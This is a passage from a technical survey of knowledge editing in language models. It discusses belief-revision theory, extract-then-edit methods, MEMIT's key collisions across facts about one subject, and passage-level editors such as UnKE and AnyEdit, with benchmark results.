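Berg's appointment poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The triple (Corven Robotics, chief executive, Tom Berg) could be true whether Berg replaced Ruiz or the two share the job. If it is added, "Ruiz is chief executive" and "Corven has only one chief executive" can't both be kept, and the triple alone doesn't determine which to remove. The full notice includes Ruiz stepping down, so the first statement should be removed.

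Liu and colleagues propose editing with such descriptions instead of triples. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to filter out CounterFact edits that no future event could bring about and to write a short event for each of the remaining 15,157. In one, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo piano concert for 2025. The description includes both the new fact and an end date for the old one, so it is clear that she once played the violin.

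Sometimes the event description replaces the edit instead of clarifying it. In the description for the metal band Anaal Nathrakh, the group was "originally created in Birmingham" and later moved to Philadelphia. The underlying CounterFact edit presumably changed where the band was formed, which no later event can do. The description removes the conflict by leaving the founding place unchanged. This suits real updates, which come from events, but it doesn't show how to resolve the original edit.

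A description also narrows the choice of anchor but doesn't fully determine it. For example, we can't tell from the Corven notice whether the offices stay in Leeds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions with too little detail leave this kind of ambiguity.

Liu and colleagues' evidence that poor anchors harm models comes from two experiments on answer certainty. In one, they put the sentence "A is located near to B" before the query "A is located in the country of", where A was a city and B varied over cities in other countries. They measured certainty as the probability of the model's most likely answer. Certainty fell when the added sentence was present, and it appeared to fall further in models with stronger reasoning abilities. They interpreted this as the effect of conflicting knowledge.

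There are simpler explanations. Two cities in different countries can be near each other, so the edit often contradicts only the distance between them. If a reliable source did place Paris near Tokyo, it would be reasonable to become less sure which country Paris is in. The baseline had no added text, so the comparison doesn't show how much an irrelevant or true sentence would have lowered the figure.

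The other experiment compared the two forms of edit. A model answered questions with either the original fact or the event description in its prompt, and the researchers estimated

$$\mathbb E_{y \sim P(y \mid x, \Theta)}\,\log P(y \mid x, \Theta)$$

by sampling five answers and averaging their log-probabilities. A higher value means that the model spreads its probability over fewer answers. The event description raised certainty for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and also for LLaMA2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5-turbo had written the questions from the event descriptions, which gave the events an obvious advantage, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with questions written from the triples alone. The events still came out ahead.

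That repetition makes the finding fairly solid, but a model can be confident in a wrong answer, and a longer text gives it more to base any answer on. Both experiments tested how a model uses a prompt and changed no weights, so they are at best indirect evidence about the weight edits criticised in the theory.

### How well the premises fit a language model

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that closure may hold only approximately in current models. The evidence suggests that it is a poor approximation for edited models. ROME and MEMIT edits don't carry over to the same fact stated in reverse, even though that inference requires no outside knowledge.

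Closure can still be a useful idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that a closed set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they believe it. On that view, $\mathcal K'$ is a standard for edited models rather than a description of them.

Even as a standard, closure makes the theorems apply to more edits than they seem to. If a model knows that Ruiz is chief executive, its closed set also contains "Ruiz is chief executive or it is raining in Lima" and "Ruiz is chief executive or it is not raining in Lima". An edit that removes Ruiz from the job contradicts neither statement alone but contradicts the two together, so it counts as non-local. The same construction works for practically any edit that contradicts an old fact. The fallacy of anchoring nothing therefore arises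 from statements that nobody would think of storing, even without an interesting case like the Eiffel Tower.

The explosion theorem is even further from how models behave. Possible answers to a prompt share a total probability of one, so a model cannot give both "Japan" and "France" a probability above one half. Liu and colleagues recognise this and predict that both answers will fall below the threshold, which would shrink the model's knowledge. That may happen, but it doesn't have to, because one answer could keep nearly all the probability. The contradiction could also persist across prompts, with the model naming Berg when asked who runs Corven and naming Corven when asked which company Ruiz runs. Neither case would make the model assert unrelated falsehoods, such as that Leeds is in Peru.

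For language models, the paper replaces logical closure with in-context deduction. A model $\Phi$, which can be stronger than the one being edited, receives a set of facts in its prompt, and any answer it gives with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ counts as following from those facts. This is practical, but the theorems do not carry over. Their proofs rely on the rule that adding premises never removes a conclusion, whereas in the first certainty experiment an added sentence made a confident answer less confident. In-context deduction also makes it nearly impossible to anchor no facts, because $\Phi$ has its own knowledge. If the prompt said only that the tower is in Tokyo, $\Phi$ would probably still answer "Japan" when asked which country the tower is in.

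The consequences of an edit depend on which old facts stay fixed, and a subject-relation-object triple alone often doesn't identify those facts.

### Whether there is one correct revision

Philosophers and computer scientists had worked on this choice for decades under the name of belief revision. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. To accept a new belief $p$, an agent with the closed belief set $K$ first gives up enough to stop believing $\neg p$, and then adds $p$:

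$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here $\div$ stands for removal and $+$ for addition followed by closure. There are usually many ways to carry out the removal. In AGM, a selection function picks the best of the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $\neg p$, and the result is what the picked subsets have in common. Liu and colleagues' procedure for building a workable anchor ends with one such subset, chosen by the order of the list. Choosing a single subset is a limiting case in AGM, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this case as having "highly unrealistic properties".

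One way to choose better is to rank beliefs by their explanatory power and information content, and give up the lowest-ranked first. "Tokyo is in Japan" supports many other beliefs, such as those about the city's language and currency, while the belief about the tower's country supports few. The ranking would therefore keep "Tokyo is in Japan" and change the tower's country. However, both the ranking and the anchor have to come from outside the logic.

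The encyclopedia also describes belief bases, which are sets of sentences that need not be closed under logical consequence and probably resemble a language model more closely. A base can contain a contradiction without containing every sentence. Bases can also represent different ways of holding the same beliefs. For example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

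Nair's reporting line works the same way. One model might store "Nair reports to Ruiz" as a separate fact, while another stores the rule that Nair reports to Ruiz if and only if Ruiz is chief executive. The two models give identical answers before the purchase, so no test of those answers could tell them apart. Their answers should differ after an edit that removes Ruiz as chief executive.

AGM does not represent time explicitly, so it does not distinguish learning that Ruiz never ran Corven from learning that she stopped in March. It also requires the agent to accept every new belief. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object to the same requirement in editing, where requests come without a source or other context. A model should accept Corven's own notice and perhaps resist a forged one, but both would produce the same triple.

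Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems, several of which concern whether a correct result exists. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no agreed way to decide how probable each option should become. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs. Their example is the raven paradox, in which seeing a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black, because that claim is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". How much support the apple gives depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An evaluator would therefore need to check an edited model's other beliefs before calling its conclusion wrong, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had done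 so.

Many consequences are only probable, so a deductive boundary excludes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Corven's finance chief has a 90% chance of staying for another year if the company remains independent and a 50% chance if Aldmoor buys it. If the notice raises the probability of a purchase from 5% to 95%, the chance that she stays should fall from 88% to 52%. Neither "she stays" nor "she leaves" belongs in the boundary, but a model that still answered 88% would have failed to account for the notice.

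To measure this kind of failure, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right probabilities are known. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. A person's occupation, for instance, depends on where they studied. From this world they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences and trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which counts how often each fact appears and works out dependent facts with

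$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

where $s$ is the person, $o_u$ runs over the possible places of study and $o_d$ is an occupation, while $r_u$ and $r_d$ are the two relations. The finance chief's 52% comes from the same kind of sum. An edit enters the Bayesian model as a new observation with a stated weight, for example 1,000 sightings of the new sentence. The language model received the same edit by fine-tuning.

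The table shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian one, in percent, before and after the edit.

| Test cases | Edited fact | Dependent fact, same subject | Same relation, another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 96 → 100 | 93 → 76 | 92 → 91 |
| Edits that should change the dependent fact | 90 → 100 | 97 → 1 | 91 → 90 |

The edits passed the usual tests and did almost no harm to other subjects. But when a new place of study should have changed a person's most likely occupation, the model gave the correct new occupation 1% of the time, presumably because it mostly still gave the old one. Its probabilities for related sentences were also incoherent. After learning a new university for the writer Grace Stone Coates, it did not give a high probability to the statement that this fact "is true".

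Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on one very small model, and they note that a larger model might do better. The size of the failure is therefore specific to this set-up. But their result shows that an edit can pass the tests for success and locality even when the model reflects almost none of its consequences.

They could mark answers right or wrong because they had chosen by hand five pairs of relations in which one depends on the other, and had given the Bayesian model the same list. That list largely serves as an anchor, and real documents do not include such a list. In the Corven notice, the new owner and chief executive are clear from the text alone. Working out who Nair now reports to also requires the old fact that she heads a division, and judging the finance chief's prospects depends on what the reader knows about Aldmoor's earlier purchases.

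## Editing a document's facts one at a time

Methods such as MEMIT cannot edit a model with the Corven notice directly, because they need triples like (Corven Robotics, chief executive, Tom Berg). The obvious workaround is to have a program extract the triples from the text and then edit each one into the model. This approach, known as extract-then-edit, would make every single-fact method usable on documents. It depends on three premises:

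1. Triples can hold the content of the document.
2. Each triple can be edited without disturbing the others.
3. The model will work out the consequences itself, such as Priya Nair now reporting to Berg.

### Writing a document as triples

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested extract-then-edit with DocTER, a benchmark of invented news reports. They took false facts from CounterFact, such as Manila being Lyon's twin city, and had ChatGPT write a press release about each one in the style of a newspaper like *The Guardian*. Reviewers read every document and discarded those that were badly written or left out the fact. This left 3,000 documents in English, averaging about 370 tokens, and 1,000 in Chinese.

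The researchers extracted triples in two ways. First, they used a chain of standard language tools to split the text into sentences, replace pronouns with names, extract triples, and drop those that were near-duplicates or did not link two named entities. Second, they gave ChatGPT the whole document and applied the same two filters to the triples it extracted. For comparison, they also edited with the original CounterFact triples, as if extraction had been perfect. The table shows results in percent for LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion weights.

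| Method | Input | Edit success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | original triple | 96.3 | 75.8 | 88.8 |
| MEMIT | ChatGPT's triples | 23.6 | 19.4 | 89.0 |
| MEMIT | tools' triples | 19.8 | 16.6 | 88.7 |
| IKE | original triple | 99.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| IKE | ChatGPT's triples | 80.1 | 65.1 | 88.1 |
| IKE | tools' triples | 83.3 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IKE | whole document | 88.3 | 55.6 | 85.3 |
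| Fine-tuning | whole document | 52.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

These scores use CounterFact's lenient comparison of two probabilities. MEMIT went from succeeding almost every time to failing about three times in four. Fine-tuning on the document did about as well as random guessing on both edit success and locality.

Missing triples explain little of the drop in MEMIT's edit success. ChatGPT's output included the original triple for 89% of documents, so missing triples should lower edit success by about 11 points, but it fell by 73. The 89% may be somewhat too high, since any triple with similar enough wording counted as a match. The tools recovered the original triple for only 58% of documents.

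Most of the other extracted triples were about something else. ChatGPT produced about ten per document, of which 15% matched the original, while the tools produced 16.5, of which 4% matched. These percentages understate how many triples were correct, because each document has only one original triple and any other correct triple counts as an error. But some of the output was useless, such as the triple (Danielle Darrieux's presence, paired with, charming demeanor), which came from a report on the actress's mother tongue.

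Even when extraction works, triples lose the links between facts and can lose hedging. One of the DocTER documents reports research suggesting that Ivanka Trump "may hold Canadian citizenship", while the matching triple lists her as Canadian. A careful reader of that document would not give the expected answer, so the documents may account for some of the whole-document methods' shortfall.

On another model, InternLM-7B, fine-tuning and MEMIT did much better on the 200 documents where the new object appeared latest than on the 200 where it appeared earliest. Since a model predicts each word from earlier ones, a sentence in which "Manila" comes before "Lyon" doesn't train it to predict "Manila" from "Lyon". MEMIT probably has the same problem because the extractor tends to keep the order used in the sentence. IKE was much less sensitive to position, since the whole fact is in the prompt when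 the model answers. All the methods generally did better when more sentences mentioned both the subject and the object.

Extraction quality also affected transfer between languages. With ChatGPT's triples, MEMIT scored 51.6% on InternLM-7B when the documents were in English and the questions in Chinese, but 31.4% when the languages were reversed. ChatGPT had extracted about 11 triples from each English document and fewer than four from each Chinese one. With the original triples, the scores were closer, at 55.2% and 47.4%. The published results for IKE with extracted triples repeat four numbers from a different table, presumably because of a copying error.

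Results on AKEW, the benchmark that presents each update as a triple, a passage and a list of extracted triples, show the same pattern for real changes. These are the percentages of successful edits to GPT-J when updates are made one at a time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Method | CounterFact: triple | Passage | Extracted | WikiUpdate: triple | Passage | Extracted |
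|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

IKE did much better with the passage than with its triples, because the extra triples made the relevant one harder to find. DocTER's results are more mixed, with documents scoring higher on edit success and triples scoring higher on paraphrases. Extracting triples therefore has no clear benefit for in-context editing, which can use the text as it is.

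Wu, Pan and colleagues also examined 100 failed MEMIT edits on CounterFact. The extracted triples were incomplete or unclear in 22 of them. In the other 78, the extraction was adequate, but the edited model gave an irrelevant answer (59 cases) or the old answer (19). They blame the number of triples in each edit.

The WikiUpdate example suggests another cause. The question is about the United Kingdom's head of government, but the extracted triple is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). The triple is correct, but its subject is Sunak. MEMIT stores facts in only one direction, so the edit does little for a question that starts from the United Kingdom. If this happens often, it could account for much of the fall to 2.3%. To avoid this, the extractor would have to write each fact in both directions or predict which direction will be needed.

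### Several facts about one subject

Many of the triples from an article share a subject, which is a particular problem for MEMIT because its key for a fact depends only on the subject and the text before it. "Corven's owner is" and "Corven's chief executive is" give the same key, but the two facts need different values, and a matrix can't produce two outputs for one input. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) call this key collision in *MEMIT-Merge*.

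A small example shows what happens. Let the shared key be $k = (1,0)$, and suppose the new owner needs the value $(4,0)$ and the new chief executive needs $(0,4)$. Ignoring the part of the formula that protects old knowledge, MEMIT looks for the output $w = Wk$ that minimises the total squared error:

$$\lVert w-(4,0)\rVert^2 + \lVert w-(0,4)\rVert^2$$

The minimum is the average, $w = (2,2)$, which contains each fact at half strength. If there were ten such facts, with values of equal length and perpendicular to each other, the average would contain each at a tenth of its strength.

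Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, derive the general form. Let $r_j$ be the change in output that fact $j$ needs. The change that fact $i$ actually gets is a mixture:

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^{\top}\Big(\sum_{\ell} k_\ell k_\ell^{\top}\Big)^{-1} k_i$$

In the example, both weights are one half, calculated with a pseudo-inverse because the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Dai and colleagues found that as they edited more facts about each of two subjects, the weight of a fact on its own output fell steadily and the weights of the subject's other facts rose. Facts about different subjects hardly mixed.

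Slightly different keys don't help much. If the second key were $(1, 0.1)$, a matrix could satisfy both facts exactly, but its second column would have to be $(-40, 40)$. Any unrelated key with a large second component would then produce a very different output. The term in MEMIT's formula that preserves old knowledge penalises such changes, so the solution would stay close to the blend.

Making the edits one after another causes a different problem, because a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. To study this, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built S²RKE, a dataset with an average of 4.9 facts per subject. CounterFact has only 1.1, which helps explain why earlier tests missed the problem. The first edit in a sequence scored much lower at the end when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. Of the six methods they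 tested, only ROME, MEMIT and a close relative of MEMIT were clearly worse at editing several facts about one subject than facts about different subjects.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of collision by giving 100 relations and objects either to 100 different people or all to one "John Smith". With one subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at just two facts and was below 50% at ten. Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that works for all the subject's facts together:

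$$v_{\text{merged}} = \arg\max_{v}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

$r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and object of the $j$-th of $n$ new facts about subject $s$, and $P_v$ is the model's probability when the edited block outputs $v$. In the small example, the search might find something like $(4,4)$, from which later layers could extract either fact depending on the question. The table gives edit success in percent for all 100 facts.

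| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |

The paper's abstract reports success above 90% for MEMIT-Merge, but at batch sizes where MEMIT still succeeds about 50% of the time. Few documents change 100 facts about one person, so the smaller batches are more relevant. Fine-tuning did about equally well with one subject or many, which supports the view that shared keys are the cause. However, it was much less reliable than MEMIT when the subjects differed.

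Merged edits can fail when the prompt differs from the one used for editing. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, edited several facts per subject and then tested them with instructions instead of the unfinished sentences used for editing. After editing with MEMIT-Merge, Qwen2.5-7B answered 75.5% of these prompts correctly and 52.8% of the paraphrased ones, compared with 26.0% and 38.7% before editing.

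To explain the failures, the researchers added random noise to the edited value until the model's accuracy on the new object dropped below a threshold such as 90%. On average, this took noise of size 93 for a single fact's value but only 23 for a merged value. Rewording the prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the edited layer's output by about 26, slightly more than the limit for a merged value. This suggests that rewording causes failures by shifting the output too far, but doesn't prove it, because the two averages are close and a shift caused by rewording is not random noise.

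Their method, RoSE, searches for the merged value using several phrasings of each fact. It also replaces the matrix that summarises old keys with the identity matrix, which reduced the shift to about 17. RoSE raised the scores to 86.7% and 63.8%, with locality only a point below the unedited model's. They then ran a test closer to real documents, editing in facts about people from long conversations. RoSE scored 21.9 out of 100 on word overlap, compared with 15.9 for MEMIT-Merge and 11.3 for the unedited model. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject in one batch, so a second notice about Corven in June would be a problem.

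Dong and colleagues' locality test also omits John Smith's unedited facts. It covers only other people and unrelated facts, such as the capital of America. John Smith's unedited facts are the most at risk, because any prompt that produces his key also gets the new value. MEMIT-Merge could therefore cause the model to place Corven's offices somewhere other than Leeds without lowering its locality score.

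### Drawing the consequences

Even a perfect set of edits would leave out the consequences that the document does not state. The RippleEdits benchmark (Cohen et al.) tests some of these consequences by combining the edited fact with an old one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when asked who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. RippleEdits covers only single edits and chains of at most two facts.

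*MQuAKE* (2023), released slightly earlier, contains questions that depend on chains of up to four facts. GPT-J answered 43.4% of them correctly before editing. After ROME edited in the new facts, GPT-J gave the correct new answer to only 7.6%. MQuAKE became the standard test of whether a model's other answers change to match an edited fact.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) documented and corrected many errors in the dataset. The main one comes from combining cases that were written separately. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while the expected answer in another still depends on his real citizenship. When all 3,000 cases in the most popular version were edited together, 998 of them (33%) conflicted with another case in this way. When only 100 were edited, the edits made the expected answers wrong for unedited cases amounting to 67% of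 the whole set. In a smaller set based on real changes, the figure was 76%. In another 672 of the 3,000 cases, every version of the question left out a link in the chain. One question was about Albert Mohler's religion when it should have been about the religion of his employer.

These errors matter most for methods that store many edits at once. The 67% and 76% figures apply only to tests that include unedited cases, which the original procedure left out. A case edited on its own also can't conflict with another. Missing links could have lowered ROME's score, but they affect less than a quarter of the cases, too few to explain a fall from 43.4% to 7.6%.

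Later editors still made basic mistakes on these chains. *CaKE* (2025) describes an edit that changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, which should make the answer to a chained question London. The model answered "Moscow" after MEMIT, "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit and "not known" after LoRA. It answered correctly after CaKE, which also trains the model on questions that require reasoning with the new fact.

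Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, shows that accuracy on two-link questions depends heavily on where the edited fact falls in the chain, which the usual average hides. If the edited fact comes last, the answer is the new object, and fine-tuned models were right 81–89% of the time. If it comes first, the model must combine the new object with a fact it learned before the edit. For example, an edit might make someone a citizen of Japan, and the question might ask for the head of state of that person's country. Fine-tuned models got only about 30% of these right, although they recalled 97–100% of the new facts and, before editing, had recalled 86–91% of the second links. CaKE did no better overall, at 27–34%. Most of the two-link questions in Shi's MQuAKE sample were of the easier kind, with the edited fact last.

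These models are not good at such chains even with facts they learned in training. Before editing, they answered 51–54% of the original questions without writing out any intermediate steps. The drop to 30% after editing is therefore a loss of a bit less than half.

Shi traced the loss to the model's internal state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The model starts using this state in its middle layers to find the second fact. After fine-tuning, the state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, compared with 23% before the edit. The model had learned to output "Japan" but mostly still treated the phrase as referring to the old country. Shi then replaced the state with the one the original model has after reading "This is about Japan". On unfinished-sentence versions of the questions, this raised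 Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%, so the model could evidently still find the second fact when given the right state.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, makes this correction part of training by adding the penalty

$$\mathcal L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

where $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's state at layer $t$ after reading the description, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state after reading the name of the new object. A second penalty keeps the states for a few other subjects where they were. LEGIBLE answered 62–71% of the harder questions, more than the unedited models had managed with their own facts.

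This is the best evidence so far that weight editing can make a model use a new fact, but it has limits. Each case was edited into a fresh copy of the model, and the harder questions combine one new fact with one old one, so they don't cover questions that need two new facts, such as whom Corven's chief executive reports to. Locality was also poor. Editing preserved only 46–66% of the facts that the models could previously recall with the same relation but a different subject, although plain fine-tuning preserved even fewer (26–42%).

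*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* finds that when the edited fact comes later in a chain of facts and its subject is only implied, models tend to look it up in deeper layers than usual. Methods like MEMIT change shallower layers, so the model may not use the edit.

Language models reason much better with a new fact when it is in the prompt. DocTER tests this reasoning with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Lyon's twin city is the capital of the Philippines. After MEMIT had edited in the original triples, LLaMA-3.1 answered 46.5% correctly, slightly below chance. It got 70.0% with the triple in an IKE prompt, and 89.0% when the prompt contained the triple and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Replacing the triple with the whole document lowered the step-by-step score to 70.7%.

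Weight edits made from extracted triples still perform poorly when the model writes out its reasoning steps. When Wu, Pan and colleagues let edited models do this on MQuAKE, GPT-J edited with MEMIT scored 18.6% with the original triples and 5.4% with extracted ones. Editing also often increases contradictions in related branches of knowledge, according to *KnowledgeSmith* (2025).

### Where separate edits are enough

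These objections to extract-then-edit don't apply when the changes are unconnected. Suppose a news digest reports new chief executives at 50 companies. Each triple has its own subject, so the keys hardly interfere, and MEMIT succeeded on 99–100% of 100 such facts in Dong and colleagues' tests. If users only ask directly who runs each company, the model doesn't have to work out any consequences either. The extractor still has to find the right triples and write them in the same direction as the question. MEMIT's success rate also fell to between 77% and 91% when prompts paraphrased the wording used for editing.

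When changes are connected, it may help to record how the triples are related. *Conflict-Aware Knowledge Editing in the Wild* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that does this, called CAKE (unrelated to CaKE). CAKE first turns the text into a graph of entities and relations, resolving ambiguous references and adding relations and alternative wordings. It then builds a second graph that connects triples whose edits would interfere with each other, and colours it so that no two connected triples share a colour. Each colour gets its own part of the parameter space, perpendicular to the others. In the key-collision example, storing $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ in separate directions could give $(4,4)$ instead of $(2,2)$. On AKEW, CAKE improved accuracy on Llama 3 by 15.43% over the next best method, with similar locality.

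However, "conflict" here means that updates to the weights interfere with each other, not that the facts contradict each other. In a presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues give "Paris is in France" and a sentence about fashion in Parisian culture as a conflicting pair, though both can be true. Colouring stops the edits from weakening each other but gives the model no information about how one fact depends on another. For Corven, it might preserve both the new owner and the new chief executive, but the model would still have to infer that Nair's reporting line has changed. AKEW's accuracy score comes from direct questions about the edited fact, so the reported gain isn't evidence that CAKE helps with such inferences.

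## Editing with the whole passage at once

CAKE, like every extract-then-edit method, needs a program that turns the text into triples. Passage editors skip that step and put the text itself into the weights. Some edit the model to write out the passage when given a particular question. Others continue the model's training on the text.

### Tying a passage to a question

MEMIT attaches a fact to the last token of its subject. A passage of several sentences often has no single subject, and the hidden state at a subject token contains no information about the words after it. The last token of the question is a more natural place for the edit, but the older methods are less accurate there. On KEBench, a dataset of single facts, moving the edit cut ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%.

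Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, measured this drop and responded with UnKE, a method that changes a whole layer of the model, including its attention block, instead of single matrices. It works in three steps:

1. Run the question $q$ through the first seven layers and take the state $h$ at the last token.
2. Search by gradient descent for a vector $\delta$ that, added to $h$, makes the remaining layers write out the passage $a$.
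3. Train all the weights of layer seven until the layer produces $h+\delta$ by itself. Two extra terms in the loss keep its output the same for the other tokens of the question and for samples of ordinary text.

The second step minimises

$$-\log P(a \mid q,\ h \to h+\delta)$$

where the arrow means that $h+\delta$ replaces $h$. The term for the question's other tokens turned out to be essential. Without it, the similarity in meaning between output and passage fell from 99.6 to 21.2 out of 100.

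In UnKE, one vector has to carry the whole passage. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, argue that this limits all such methods, because a change to one state has less and less influence on tokens further along. In their tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit declined sharply once the target text was longer than about 30 tokens. AnyEdit therefore cuts the passage into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ of 40 or 50 tokens and finds a separate vector for each:

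$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\ -\log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1},\ h_k \to h_k+\delta)$$

Here $X$ is the question and $h_k$ is the state at the last token before chunk $k$. A weight update like MEMIT's or UnKE's then makes the model produce these states itself. Given the question, the edited model generates the first chunk, the state at the end of that chunk leads it to generate the second, and so on.

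Jiang and colleagues justify the method with the chain rule for mutual information, and their derivation drops a term along the way. A simpler argument is enough. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its chunks, each given the ones before:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

Making each factor large makes the product large. Editing in chunks raised MEMIT's score for reproducing passages from 30.5 to 93.0 on Llama-3 (8 billion weights), and UnKE's from 93.3 to 99.7. These are ROUGE-L scores out of 100, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Editing in chunks took about 25% longer on average.

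AnyEdit chooses each vector for one chunk, although everything the model writes later also depends on that vector. μKE, a 2025 successor, addresses this. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using nested "Matryoshka-style" updates and adaptive loss weights to preserve the dependence of later text on earlier updates.

Another weakness of AnyEdit is that chunks of fixed length can end anywhere. In one worked solution, a cut separated "6 is the product of" from "2 and 3". Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, cut where the text is surprising. They calculate the surprisal of every token,

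$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and start a new chunk at each of the tokens with the highest values. In the example, the cut then fell after the end of the sentence.

Tian and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. One is a bound on how much the other chunks can disturb chunk $j$:

$$\lVert \mathcal E_j\rVert \le \sum_{t \ne j} \lVert\delta_t\rVert\,\lvert k_t^{\top} A\, k_j\rvert$$

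where $k_t$ is the key for chunk $t$ and $A$ is a matrix calculated from ordinary text. Interference is small when the keys are dissimilar, which is the same condition that MEMIT violates when it edits several facts about one subject. Surprise-based cuts produced less similar chunks than fixed ones, with an average similarity of 0.51 compared with 0.59. The other reason is that the state just before a token influences that token more than earlier states do. Cutting before a surprising token puts an edited state where the model most needs help.

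The second reason may matter more than Tian and colleagues suggest by emphasizing meaningful boundaries. In the Corven notice, "Mei" is probably harder to predict than the first word of any sentence, so a cut could fall between Lin's job title and her name. That would be a good place for an edit even though it divides the meaning poorly.

Tian and colleagues compared the two ways of cutting on EditEverything, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues that includes solutions to mathematics problems, computer code, news and poetry. The average word-overlap score rose from 72.6 to 75.0 on Llama-3.1, from 81.8 to 85.3 on Qwen2.5 and from 42.3 to 50.1 on the older Llama-2. The largest gain was on code, where Llama-2's score rose from 50.8 to 70.5.

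### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

All of these scores measure recitation, and a model can recite a text without being able to use it. One item in EditEverything asks for the value of $\log_y(x^4)$ when $\log_x(y^3)=2$. The correct answer is 6, since $x^2=y^3$ and so $x^4=y^6$, but the target solution contains a mistake and ends with 3/8. After editing with AnyEdit, Qwen2.5 reproduced the faulty solution, and Jiang and colleagues present this as a successful edit. The copies edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered 6, which counts as a failure. AnyEdit's result gives no reason to think the model would apply the same faulty rule to another problem.

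UnKEBench, the benchmark that Deng and colleagues built for UnKE, also tests the details of each passage. It contains 1,000 passages of false information, taken from a dataset designed to contradict what language models already know. For each passage, ChatGPT wrote a main question, a paraphrase of it, and several sub-questions with answers of at most 15 tokens. One passage describes the organist Maurice Le Boucher. The main question is what his profession is and why he is so sought-after, and the expected answer is the entire passage. One sub-question is how long he has played the organ, and the expected answer is "Over 20 years".

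The table gives Deng and colleagues' results for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. The first two columns are ROUGE-L scores for reciting the passage, and the last measures factual accuracy on the sub-questions.

| Method | Main question | Paraphrased question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| IKE (passage in the prompt, no demonstrations) | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

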